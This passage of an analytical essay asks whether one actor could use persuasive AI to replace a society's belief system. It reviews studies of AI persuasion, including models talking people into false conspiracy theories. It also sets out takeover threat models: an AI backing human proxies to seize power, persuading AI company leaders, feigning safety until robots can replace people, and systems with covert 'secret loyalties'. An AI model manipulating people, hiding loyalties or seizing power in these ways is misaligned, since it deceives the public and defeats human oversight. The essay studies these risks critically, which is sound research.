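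Finally, Barnes treats what the most charismatic humans could achieve, given plenty of time and information about their target, as a lower bound on what is possible, and she expects that bound to be quite high. An AI could give that much attention to millions of people at once. She also thinks developers could train for this without an AI that plans far ahead, by rewarding it according to a listener's opinions a few days after a conversation.

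The first premise is most plausible for persuasion over months by a system that someone likes and relies on. In a single short conversation, each increase in model size or in the number of claims adds less persuasion than the last, and a reader can only read so fast. These limits matter much less over months, because the system can return to a subject before the effect fades and can learn what works on that person. Super-persuasion of this kind would probably look more like a long friendship than like hypnosis, and hardly anyone has measured what it could do.

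## From changed opinions to a changed belief system

The argument's second premise is that super-persuasion could change a whole belief system, not only opinions on single issues. Giving up Catholicism may change someone's marriage and how they spend Sunday mornings, while changing their mind about nuclear power can leave both unaffected.

### What holds a belief system together

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, argued that "constraint" ties the parts of a belief system together, and used the word in two senses. Static constraint is how well we can predict a person's other beliefs from one we already know. For example, if we know that an American opposes the expansion of Social Security, we can guess fairly well that they also oppose nationalised industries and steeply progressive income taxes. Dynamic constraint is the probability that someone who changes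 one idea will feel that they have to change others to compensate.

Some ideas are also more central than others. Converse imagined a voter who likes both a party and one of its policies. If the party switches sides on the policy, the voter has to reconsider one or the other, and the one they keep is more central. Similarly, a believer who hears a strong argument against a doctrine can give up the doctrine or decide that the persuader is lying, and distrusting a stranger is usually much easier.

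Converse thought that belief systems were held together mainly by social forces, less by psychology, and only a little by logic. The Shakers, an American sect, combined plain dress, celibacy and shared property with a love of labour-saving inventions, including an early washing machine. Someone who knew only the Amish, who also withdrew from the world, would have expected the Shakers to hate machines. The temperance movement seemed a natural ally of the small-town right in the 1960s, but eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

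Converse gave two social explanations for why certain ideas go together. People in the same position in society share interests and information, so they tend to arrive at the same combinations of ideas. Also, a very small number of people assemble ideas into packages, which everyone else receives as natural wholes. Most people learn which ideas go together without learning why. Converse expected that a large majority of Americans knew that communists were atheists, but he would have been surprised if more than a quarter even tried to explain the connection.

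If logic held a belief system together, a persuader could change one important belief and wait for the rest to follow. Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, tested this with survey experiments. They gave randomly chosen people information that bore directly on one issue, then asked for their opinions on that issue and related ones. Opinions on the first issue changed, but the change mostly didn't spread to the related issues, even among political elites whose opinions fitted together well. Another of their experiments suggested that elites are consistent because other people may criticize them when they aren't.

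Most of the earlier research they review found similar results. Senators' arguments against wasteful spending in one area generally left people's views on other spending unchanged, and experiments that raised trust in government did not change support for redistribution. In one notable exception, doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed opinions on gay rights.

These experiments are limited evidence about super-persuasion. Coppock and Green used convenience samples, and a far larger change in one belief might have consequences that ordinary changes don't. Time may also matter. Converse described a researcher who scattered the parts of a few logical arguments through a long questionnaire. A week later the students' answers were more consistent, apparently because they had thought about the ideas close together. An AI that talked to someone for months could put their beliefs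 side by side much more deliberately.

Still, a persuader who wanted to replace a belief system would probably have to change a great many beliefs separately, or take over from whoever tells people which beliefs go together. Taking over looks easier. If people learn what goes together from a party, a church or their friends, an AI they trusted more than any of these could tell them instead, without arguing for each belief in turn. Barnes's test of whether people come to prefer the AI to other sources therefore fits the second premise better than a percentage-point shift does.

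But older sources of belief, such as churches, have advantages that an AI adviser on a phone lacks. A church has schools, buildings and paid staff, and its members hear the same things and repeat them to one another. Someone who loses their faith still has to tell their family, so an AI would need to persuade the family as well, preferably at about the same time.

### Conspiracy theories as a test case

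Conspiracy theories are the closest thing to deep beliefs that researchers have tried to change with AI at scale. Many psychologists thought that people held such theories to satisfy needs for certainty, control or uniqueness, and that evidence would therefore hardly change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that nobody had offered believers good enough evidence. Believers often know more about their theory than sceptics do, and two people may believe the same theory for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal can fail to address either person's reasons.

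In their experiments, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. The AI, GPT-4 Turbo, received these answers and tried to talk the participants out of the theory in three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to it about a neutral topic. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

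Belief fell by about 20%. In the original analysis of the first experiment, it fell 16.8 points more than in the control group, and 27% of the people who had argued with the AI ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the controls. In a second experiment, belief fell by 12.3 points. Among people from the first experiment, the effect had not detectably faded after ten days or after two months.

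The paper has since needed a correction. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published screening rules didn't match those used in the analysis, and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data for samples of 748 and 1,346 people, and still reported a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. Some independent support comes from the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who told Retraction Watch for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

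This effect was much more durable than the effects of AI persuasion on policy views. One possible reason is that many conspiracy theories rest on specific factual claims, and a person who learns why a particular photograph looks odd doesn't easily unlearn it. Another is that the AI was moving people towards what most newspapers and neighbours already said, so they kept meeting support for their new view. A first mover promoting an unfamiliar belief system would not have that support.

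The most relevant result for the second premise is the effect on people who gave the theory the highest importance in their understanding of the world. It was only 5.8 points, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 11. So the AI could move central beliefs, but apparently much less than peripheral ones, as we would expect from Converse's account.

In the first experiment, average belief in fifteen other well-known conspiracy theories, which the AI had not discussed, also fell by about 3 points. That looks like dynamic constraint, perhaps because the theories share a general distrust of official accounts. But the drop was less than a fifth of the effect on the theory the AI did discuss.

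Researchers have since tried the method on harder cases. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found that it works on theories that have been part of anti-Jewish prejudice for centuries. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested it on theories that were only days old. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, they recruited 1,514 Americans who believed such theories after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. The chatbot could counter these theories too, although few established rebuttals existed yet.

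### Talking people into a conspiracy theory

A malicious first mover would want to create false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI is persuasive only when it argues for the truth. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. They fact-checked the theories and classed 91% of them as false.

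| AI model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue truthfully | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points |

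(These are changes from before to after the conversation. There was no control group, because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change among controls.)

On average, then, truth had no consistent advantage. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was an exception. It mostly argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, so belief fell by 14 points. Instructing the model to argue truthfully also helped considerably, partly because it sometimes switched sides as it listed the facts. But it could still mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out the context. Participants also rated the AI's arguments higher when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it, and in the first experiment their trust in AI rose more when it promoted the theory.

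These numbers may overstate how deeply people's beliefs changed. In one conversation, standard GPT-4o convinced someone that the government spreads chemicals from aeroplanes to control behaviour, raising their confidence from 49% to 99%. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, their confidence dropped to 10%. If a belief can rise and fall that far in one sitting, not much else in the person's life depends on it. On average in the first experiment, the correction also took belief below its starting point, by 5.8 points.

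The researchers also chose people who were undecided, because believers and sceptics differ in too many other ways to compare fairly. As a result, nobody was asked to abandon a conviction. Leaving people deceived would have been unethical, so there is no two-month follow-up to show whether the false beliefs would have lasted.

People who trusted AI more changed their opinions more, in both directions, while frequent users of AI were somewhat more resistant. Political leaning and religiosity made no reliable difference. This slightly weakens the hope that a society's most committed groups would resist, although religious commitment probably protects an opinion about Area 51 less than it protects the religion itself.

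### How much attention it would take

Even a very good persuader needs an audience. Suppose a first mover wants to give 50 million adults one conversation each, of the kind that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. At 14 minutes each, the total is

50,000,000 × 14 ÷ 60 ≈ 11.7 million hours.

Human canvassers working 1,800 hours a year would need about 6,500 person-years to do this. An AI would write about 1,760 words in each conversation. Models produce text in tokens, which average roughly three-quarters of an English word, so this comes to about 2,350 tokens per person, or 117 billion in all. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost about $1.2 million. The model also has to reread the conversation before every reply, which might double or triple the cost, but a moderately successful software company could still afford it.

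The listeners' 11.7 million hours would cost £140 million at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, about £12 an hour. That is more than a hundred times the basic computing bill. Most of the effect would be gone within a year. Holding a conversation every week for a year would take about 12 hours of each person's time, or 600 million hours altogether.

Hackenburg and colleagues say that such long conversations would be hard to reproduce outside paid surveys, and that digital content generally varies much more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is per viewing. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to include the cost of getting people's attention. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with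 ordinary campaign methods, which is a useful but not dramatic saving. They also thought ordinary methods were much easier to scale up.

A persuader might not have to buy attention if it controlled a chatbot that people already used. Hundreds of millions of people talk to such systems every week, and some of those conversations are about politics. But users come with their own questions, and they would soon leave a chatbot that kept answering them with unrelated arguments about religion. The persuader would therefore have to rely on small biases in answers that people actually wanted. Nobody knows how a year of slightly slanted answers would compare in effect with 14 minutes of concentrated argument.

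### Converting people one by one

The most obvious way to change a society's belief system is to convert most of its members. Early Christianity is perhaps the best-known success. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40% a decade. At that rate, there would have been about 34 million (1,000 × 1.4³¹) by the year 350, a little over half the population of the Roman Empire.

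The starting figure is a guess, and Stark chose the growth rate to fit rough estimates of how many Christians there were later. But the calculation does show that steady growth of about 3.4% a year was enough to reach those numbers without a miracle. Stark pointed out that the Mormons had grown at a similar rate over their first century.

At Stark's growth rate for early Christianity, a creed takes almost 120 years to go from 1% of a population to 50%. A super-persuader that could spread a creed ten times as fast would still need almost 12 years. To finish within one year, it would have to be about 120 times as fast.

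New religions grow exponentially because each convert can recruit only a few others, while an AI could talk to everyone on the first day. But Stark thought that conversion depended mainly on personal ties. He and John Lofland had studied early American followers of the Unification Church, and found that people joined when their attachments to members came to outweigh their attachments to outsiders, and often accepted the doctrine later. An AI companion could provide one such attachment, and a network of fake companions could perhaps imitate a congregation, but the convert would still have their existing friends and relatives.

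*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post otherwise confident that AI could take power, accepts that adults are hard to convert because they already have competing beliefs. It says that religions have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest or adoption, and suggests that an AI could target children if adults proved too difficult. This may well work, but it would take a generation, and an AI is unlikely to have twenty years before people learn to resist it.

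The post also cites "AI psychosis", a popular name for cases in which people develop delusions during long conversations with chatbots, as evidence that existing systems can take over some minds. These cases show that a chatbot can be involved in a drastic change of belief. However, the author thinks those affected are probably more mentally ill than average, and delusions that people develop separately don't form a shared belief system.

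### Cascades and tipping points

Societies sometimes change much faster than people can be converted to new beliefs. Communist governments across Eastern Europe fell within months in 1989, surprising almost everyone, including many of the people who overthrew them. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran explained this by what he called preference falsification, which means hiding what you really want because saying so is dangerous or embarrassing. In his account, each person has a threshold, the amount of open opposition they must see before joining in.

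Imagine ten people who all secretly dislike their government. The first will protest alone. The others need to see 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 people protesting before they join. The first person protests, nobody follows, and the government looks secure. Now suppose that one of the people who needed to see two protesters becomes slightly braver and needs only one. That person joins the first protester, which makes two, enough for the next person to join, and so on until all ten are in the street. The number of people protesting has gone from one to ten, although their opinions have barely changed.

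This should interest a first mover because it requires so little persuasion, but the first mover has to know whom to persuade. People's thresholds for speaking out are private, which is why Kuran thought revolutions of this kind would keep surprising people. A first mover whose AI millions of people confided in might have a much better idea of who was privately fed up and how close they were to saying so. The AI could also tell each doubter, truthfully or not, that many others agreed with them.

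But cascades work only when many people have already stopped believing in the old system, or never did, so they can't put just any belief system in place. Eastern Europeans in 1989, for example, could already see that the shops were empty and didn't need to be persuaded of it. Once the new side is winning, some people will also pretend to support it for the same reasons they pretended to support the old one, so a cascade can change what a society professes long before it changes what people believe.

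Persuading people privately may not be enough to start a cascade either. In their fourth experiment on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a social media post and say how likely they would be to share it. After the AI had argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok had argued for one, the share rose by less than 9 points, which could have been due to chance. People had become more inclined to believe the theory, but not much more willing to say so publicly. The posts were only an exercise, but if real converts behaved the same way, they mostly wouldn't know about one another, and a cascade would be less likely.

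A small group that never hides its view can also change the view of a larger group. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues formed online groups of 20 to 30 people who earned money by agreeing with a partner on a name for a person in a photograph. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people told to keep using a different one. The rest of the group tended to switch when these committed people made up about a quarter of it, but smaller minorities failed to change the name.

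A first mover could create committed minorities cheaply, using AI accounts that post indefinitely and never change position. Seven such accounts added to an online group of 20 real people would make up more than 25% of the group. But the participants in the experiment had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they were paid to agree. Parishioners have reasons to keep their beliefs, so if a quarter of a congregation started denying the resurrection, the parish would be more likely to split than to change its belief. The members would probably also notice that they had never met any of the newcomers.

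### What propaganda did on the radio

There are also historical cases in which one side suddenly gained control of a powerful new medium. Maja Adena and colleagues, in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), compared places with better and worse radio reception. From 1929 the Weimar government broadcast news that favoured it, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could listen. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and used the radio for Nazi propaganda. By the election on 5 March, five weeks later, the effect had reversed.

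A reversal within five weeks is some of the best evidence that control of a medium can change behaviour before people adapt. But the reversal was in votes, and it happened while the Nazis were also arresting and beating their opponents. The comparison between places partly accounts for this violence, which wasn't confined to places with good radio reception. Later, the radio helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews.

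Antisemitic broadcasts were most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism, and they backfired where antisemitism had historically been weak. So the radio seems to have swayed some voters who were still open to persuasion, while its antisemitic propaganda mostly activated existing hatred. Even with a monopoly on broadcasting and the support of the police, the Nazis could not produce the belief they wanted everywhere.

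The other well-known case is RTLM, the Rwandan station that urged its listeners to kill Tutsis during the 1994 genocide. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive the signal with nearby villages where hills blocked it. He estimated that the broadcasts were responsible for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence. Much of the effect on militia violence was indirect, as participation spread to neighbouring villages.

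Others doubt that the station mattered so much. The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed perpetrators, had already argued in 2007 that RTLM was not a primary cause of the genocide and its broadcasts had an effect only within a wider context of violence. Gordon Danning (2018) questioned how much one can infer about the station's influence from measures of where people could receive it.

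On either view, RTLM is weak evidence that propaganda can create a belief system. Rwanda already had a civil war, armed militias and decades of official ethnic division. Listeners probably learned from the broadcasts that the killing had begun, that the authorities approved and that their neighbours were taking part. That information can be enough to make people act, and a very large number of people can die as a result, without much change in what listeners believed a month earlier.

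Radio is arguably a poor model of super-persuasion, because a broadcaster says the same thing to everyone and can't answer objections. An AI could have used different arguments in the German towns where antisemitic broadcasts backfired, but it isn't clear that this would have made the campaign succeed there, since the experiments on policy opinions found little benefit from tailoring arguments to individuals.

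### Persuading a few powerful people

If converting millions is slow, an AI might do better to concentrate on a few powerful people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a superintelligent AI could choose human proxies and help them take over countries, as Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon did. The argument was a reply to a friend who thought there was something like an efficient market for power, in which people adapt to new tricks and rivals push back, so nobody can hack a society the way one hacks a computer.

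One objection is that men like Lenin and Hitler were lucky in their times. Both wrote about their plans years beforehand, which the post treats as a sign that skill and intention mattered. The post also argues that an AI could wait for a crisis, as Lenin did, or help to cause one. It could back many ambitious people and drop those who made no progress. AI itself may also create the crisis, for instance by putting large numbers of people out of work.

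The portfolio is the best part of this argument, because it turns a small chance of success for each proxy into a much larger chance for the AI. If each of 100 would-be dictators had an independent 2% chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But the chances would not be independent, because conspirators who share a secret adviser can expose one another. If one of them talked to a journalist, that could ruin the other 99's chances.

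The post then suggests a shorter path, in which the AI persuades the leader of an AI company. Such leaders tend to expect good results from AI, and they are attached to what they have built. Whoever controlled the company could spy through software that its models had written and influence its chatbot's users, which would solve the problem of reach almost at once. The AI would need unusual success with only one or two people, and it could spend hundreds of hours on each. A persuader that worked on one listener in ten could not convert a country, but it might win over two people from a list of twenty executives and ministers.

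Several readers raised the good objection that persuasion involves more than words. Cult leaders have used drugs, isolation and group pressure, and an AI that can only send messages cannot use any of these directly. Powerful people also have colleagues, spouses and lawyers who notice when they start behaving strangely. But powerful people are used to taking advice, and an adviser who has been right about everything else for two years would not need to seem strange to persuade them.

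Another reader asked what an AI would do with its power if it still needed humans to run civilisation, and how this would differ from a chief executive imposing his own values on everyone. One answer was that the AI would convince people it was safe, speed up the building of robots that could replace them, and then take over. In that scenario, the society's belief system would hardly have to change, because people would only need to hold one false belief, that the AI was safe, until robots could replace them.

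Winning over a society's leaders is only the first step in changing what the society believes. Between 1534 and 1559 the English crown broke with Rome, became more thoroughly Protestant, returned to Rome and broke with it again. Each time, a small number of people needed only months to change what every parish church had to teach. The parishioners' own beliefs took decades to follow, and by then the campaign was widely known.

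## Whether one actor could get far enough ahead

The third premise requires one actor to get ahead in persuasion and stay ahead long enough to use the ability. That actor might have a better model, better data on what persuades whom, or a channel through which it already reaches many people. A lead in models may disappear within weeks, while a channel can last for years, so these advantages are best considered separately.

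How long a lead would have to last depends largely on the audience. If the imagined persuader talked to the same people every week, and every conversation worked as well as the first, its effect would reach about 53 points after seven conversations and eventually level off at about 68. Seven weeks might therefore be enough for a persuader with a willing audience and an endless supply of good arguments. It would need much longer if it had to find its audience first, ran short of arguments, or was trying to replace a whole belief system.

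### How long the best model stays ahead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. These scores and the models' release dates show how long each company led before a competitor overtook it.

| Company | Model | Took the lead | Days until a competitor passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 84 |
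| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 29 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 103 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 70 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 14 |

The median lead is about seven weeks. (OpenAI stayed ahead on 5 February 2026 only because it released a new model on the same day as Anthropic.) Some of these leads are negligible. Grok 4, for example, beat o3 by less than 0.2 points, while each score is uncertain by several points.

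Rivals who can download a model don't need to build their own. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated three months. The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and about seven for reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

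These figures may be too low. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into seven or eight. But the post also mentions that people who run private tests on Chinese open models often use outside hosting companies, and if those companies run the models badly, the gap looks larger than it is.

None of this measures persuasion, and a model's size is a poor guide to how persuasive it is. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, Grok-3 shifted opinions by 9.1 points and the newer version of GPT-4o by 11.8, although Grok-3 had probably taken about twelve times as much computation to train.

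### What a few months are worth

We can still estimate roughly how much a lead would increase persuasion. In the same experiments, ten times more training computation raised persuasion by about 1.6 points. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computation behind leading models has been growing more than tenfold a year, counting better algorithms as extra computation. At that rate, a four-month lead would add about half a point, and an eight-month lead about one point.

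A first mover could probably gain more from post-training. The two versions of GPT-4o that differed by 3.5 points came out less than eight months apart. But that gap is smaller than the AI's current lead over elite debaters, which is itself well short of super-persuasion.

Others can also copy post-training methods. University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as massive commercial ones. The numbers only partly support this. With persuasion training, the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, rose from about 6 points to about 9. That roughly matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took about fifty times as much computation to train and scored 8.6. It was still nearly three points behind the best model, the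 March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

The small model also relied on a large one to choose among its drafts. This judge was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service, which OpenAI could refuse to a customer it distrusted. That obstacle has probably gone, because Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, could presumably serve as the judge instead. It scores about 152 on Epoch's index, against 129 for a late-2024 version of GPT-4o.

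The results for the other models were similar. Adding the judge raised open models from 7.3 points to about 9.6, and commercial ones from 9.8 to about 10.4, on the baselines that Hackenburg and colleagues give. The gap between the two kinds shrank from 2.5 points to less than one. (This is only a rough comparison, because the averages come from different sets of experiments.)

### Models that outsiders never see

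A first mover might never release its most persuasive model, in which case none of these comparisons would include it. Epoch's data list one unreleased system, a mathematical assistant from Google DeepMind, without a score. Companies also test new models internally before launch. If they all wait about equally long, the delay lengthens their lead over everyone else without changing which company is ahead.

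A company could gain an advantage even without a technical lead, by selling a model that refuses certain persuasion tasks and keeping an unrestricted one for its own staff. Companies can sell models with such limits, as GPT-5.2 mostly argued against conspiracy theories when researchers told it to promote them.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn about exclusive access of this kind in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They examine how a small group could seize a state, and they think the leaders of an AI project might keep some abilities, including persuasion, to themselves. They also describe "secret loyalties", where an AI system appears to serve its users but covertly serves one person. This would give a persuader much of the reach they need, because ministries and newspapers would install the system themselves. If these systems helped to build their successors, they could pass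 the loyalty on, and the advantage would outlast any single model.

A lead of a few months could also matter more than it does now. If AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a company four months ahead would have the equivalent of a 40-month lead at today's pace. By the arithmetic above, extra computation alone would then add about five points, and a new method of persuasion could add much more.

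However, they expect research to speed up less where it depends on slow experiments, and they note that people are hard to speed up. A company can hold a million conversations at once, but it still has to wait a month to find out what those people believe a month later. Unless AI can simulate people well enough to replace them in experiments, it will probably improve more slowly at lasting persuasion than at mathematics or programming.

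### The overhang

One actor might also get ahead suddenly if neglected methods of persuasion became cheap and safe enough to try. Kokotajlo thought this could lead to a burst of progress, and he called the backlog of methods an "overhang". His example was drugs that make people suggestible. Hardly anyone outside projects such as MKUltra seems to have looked for them, and AI is making it cheaper to search for drugs of every kind.

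He thought something similar might be true of conversation. Some strategies may not work at all until every part is right, and a human persuader never meets enough similar people to refine them. A system with records of millions of conversations might learn that a certain kind of listener rejects an argument at first and gets flustered when challenged, but accepts it a week later if the persuader was sympathetic and changed the subject.

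There is little sign of large untapped gains in persuasion within single conversations. Choosing replies for persuasiveness barely made commercial models more persuasive, so ordinary development may already have captured most of the easy gains, and advertisers have a strong incentive to look for more. But Kokotajlo's imagined strategy takes at least a week. If people have overlooked a powerful method, it more likely involves persuasion over weeks or months, which hardly anyone has studied.

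Even then, an overhang would explain a rapid gain better than it would explain a long lead. When falling costs allow one actor to develop a method, they soon allow others to do the same. The first actor would stay ahead only if its competitors had scruples that it lacked, or if the method required data that they couldn't get.

### Data that rivals cannot buy

The companies that run popular chatbots have the most data on how people respond to AI. When a user argues back, asks for more or changes the subject, the company can see how the user reacted to the last reply. It can train the next version on these conversations, and a better version may attract more users and so collect more data. Kokotajlo expected such tools to learn constantly from the whole population, whereas earlier propagandists got only late and unreliable signs of whether they were succeeding.

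In October 2025, Sam Altman said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. If one in a thousand of them has one political conversation with it a week, OpenAI receives 800,000 of these conversations a week. That is about fourteen times the 56,283 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their judge.

But the researchers also knew how far each participant's opinion had moved. Ordinary users don't rate their opinions before and after a chat, so a company would have to ask them or infer a change from what they said later. Measuring the change seems to matter a good deal. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, the models did not become detectably more persuasive. The judge, which did help, was trained on the measured changes of opinion. A huge archive of chats without those measurements may therefore be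 less useful than you would expect from its size.

A rival could also buy results of this kind fairly cheaply, so data on single conversations can't give anyone much of a head start. Paying participants £12 an hour for 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000, which a small company or a medium-sized political campaign could afford.

Data on long relationships could give a longer lead, because spending more doesn't shorten the time needed to collect the data. A company that has followed the same people for two years can find out which of their changes of mind lasted. A competitor that starts today would need two years to learn the same about its own users. This is probably the strongest argument for a durable lead in persuasive skill. But the first company also has to wait for its data, so its ability would grow over years rather than suddenly.

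### Who owns the audience

In *Sophistry on Steroids*, the philosopher Robin McKenna argues that persuasive AI should worry us even if it never becomes much more persuasive than people. He compares it to the sophists of ancient Greece, who taught rhetoric for money and are popularly remembered as willing to argue for any conclusion. People who think about a public question depend on others for arguments, and McKenna calls this supply a "marketplace of arguments". Ideally, it offers a fair sample of the good arguments on each side.

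People need time and effort to produce an argument, so until now nobody could flood public debate with them. A company with AI could produce so many arguments for one side that people would hardly see the other sides, even if each argument was sound and the company meant well. Because a leading model is so expensive to build, McKenna expects very few companies to have this power.

His point about cost is weaker than it looks, because anyone can download a model that, without being a leading one, can write arguments by the million. Getting people to read them is much harder, so his worry about ownership applies better to the channels that distribute arguments than to the models.

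Channels may also become harder for outsiders to use. Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms already control access through identity checks, and expect them to do so more as AI becomes more powerful. Such checks would keep out an outsider's persuasive accounts but wouldn't stop the platform's owner.

An established channel to users can last far longer than a lead in model quality. Google has handled roughly nine in ten web searches for well over a decade, although other companies have offered decent search engines throughout. People may find it easier to leave a chatbot, especially a dishonest one. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that users in an open market will prefer honest and reliable models. That preference would protect people only if they could recognise dishonesty, which participants in the 2026 experiments mostly failed to do.

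A short lead in persuasive skill might also bring a longer lead in the number of people reached. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that countries with a temporary technological advantage have often consolidated it by seizing land. Russia, partly thanks to better weapons, increased its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and modern Russia is still powerful largely because of that land. Similarly, a company whose assistant was much more enjoyable to talk to than any other for three months might attract users who stayed after its competitors caught up.

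But no company has the whole audience. Google, Meta and OpenAI each reach hundreds of millions of people or more, and many people use all three companies' products. If one of them slanted its answers, its users would still see the others' answers.

A government can do more to remove competitors. It can block foreign chatbots and decide which domestic ones may operate, as China does. Only persuaders who can reach a society compete there, so a state could have a long head start over its own citizens even with a model several months behind the world's best. This is the easiest way for the third premise to hold. But a hidden campaign is less plausible in such countries, because people there generally know who controls what they read.

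### Concentration or wide access

Cheap persuasion might help weak actors most. A village campaigning against a motorway could never have afforded the champion debaters that construction companies could hire. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that inexpensive AI could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals. They add that citizens might end up better informed, since AI persuades largely by supplying information. This depends on whether people can absorb so much information and whether it is true. In the team's experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less so.

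They also give two reasons to expect the opposite. Large corporations, political campaigns and states may get the most capable systems first, and could use them to replace professional persuaders altogether in text-based campaigns. And even if both sides of a dispute use the same system, the company that built it can decide which positions it will argue for, so giving every user equal access still leaves that company with the power.

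Jack Clark, in *Import AI 462*, asks who should have highly persuasive AI. If society leaves this to the market, he expects advertising and marketing to become much more effective, which could harm everyone else. If only governments have it, authoritarian ones could use it to stay in power. Clark, who co-founded the AI supplier Anthropic, doesn't propose an answer.

Getting people's attention costs far more than computing, which favours those who are already strong. AI makes good arguments cheap but barely changes the price of an audience. The villagers could now have their champion debater, which may well be enough to win over a dozen councillors. In a national campaign, however, the construction companies could still buy far more of the audience.

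Even so, concentrating the ability in a few companies does not by itself give any one of them a head start. Five companies that each slanted public debate could do a lot of damage, but they would also interfere with one another's efforts. For one company to have no competition, the other four would have to fall behind, choose not to use the ability, or work with it toward the same ends.

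## Whether the ability or its use could stay hidden

A first mover that relied on secrecy, as the fourth premise allows, could hide the ability, so that outsiders don't know such persuasion is possible. It could hide the campaign, so that people don't realise anyone is trying to change their minds. Or it could campaign openly and hide only who is sponsoring it.

One of these secrets can come out while the others stay hidden. Readers of *Encounter*, a British magazine founded in 1953, could see that it opposed communism, but they didn't learn until 1966 and 1967 that the CIA had been paying for it. In the same way, people might notice a new creed spreading remarkably fast, and even trace it to a group of accounts, without finding out who ran the accounts or why the arguments were so good. They would probably attribute its spread to hard times or a gifted preacher.

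Hiding the ability probably helps a persuader most, because people can't prepare for a method they have never heard of. Hiding the sponsor helps mainly when people would reject the message if they knew who sent it. Hiding that an AI wrote the message may not help much, since labels saying so have not been found to make messages less persuasive.

### Who would measure the ability

A company could train an extremely persuasive model without knowing it if nobody tested for persuasion. OpenAI's 2023 framework graded its models on persuasion, but the company dropped the category on 15 April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company closely tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. A harm counts as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds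 of billions of dollars.

OpenAI stated that persuasion didn't fit these criteria, but didn't say which ones persuasion failed. It also said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that it would continue to study persuasion and investigate misuse. Under OpenAI's definition of severe harm, an imposed belief system would not qualify if nobody died and the economy kept running. The last criterion depends partly on whether people could undo the change, which is the point at issue in the argument's fifth premise.

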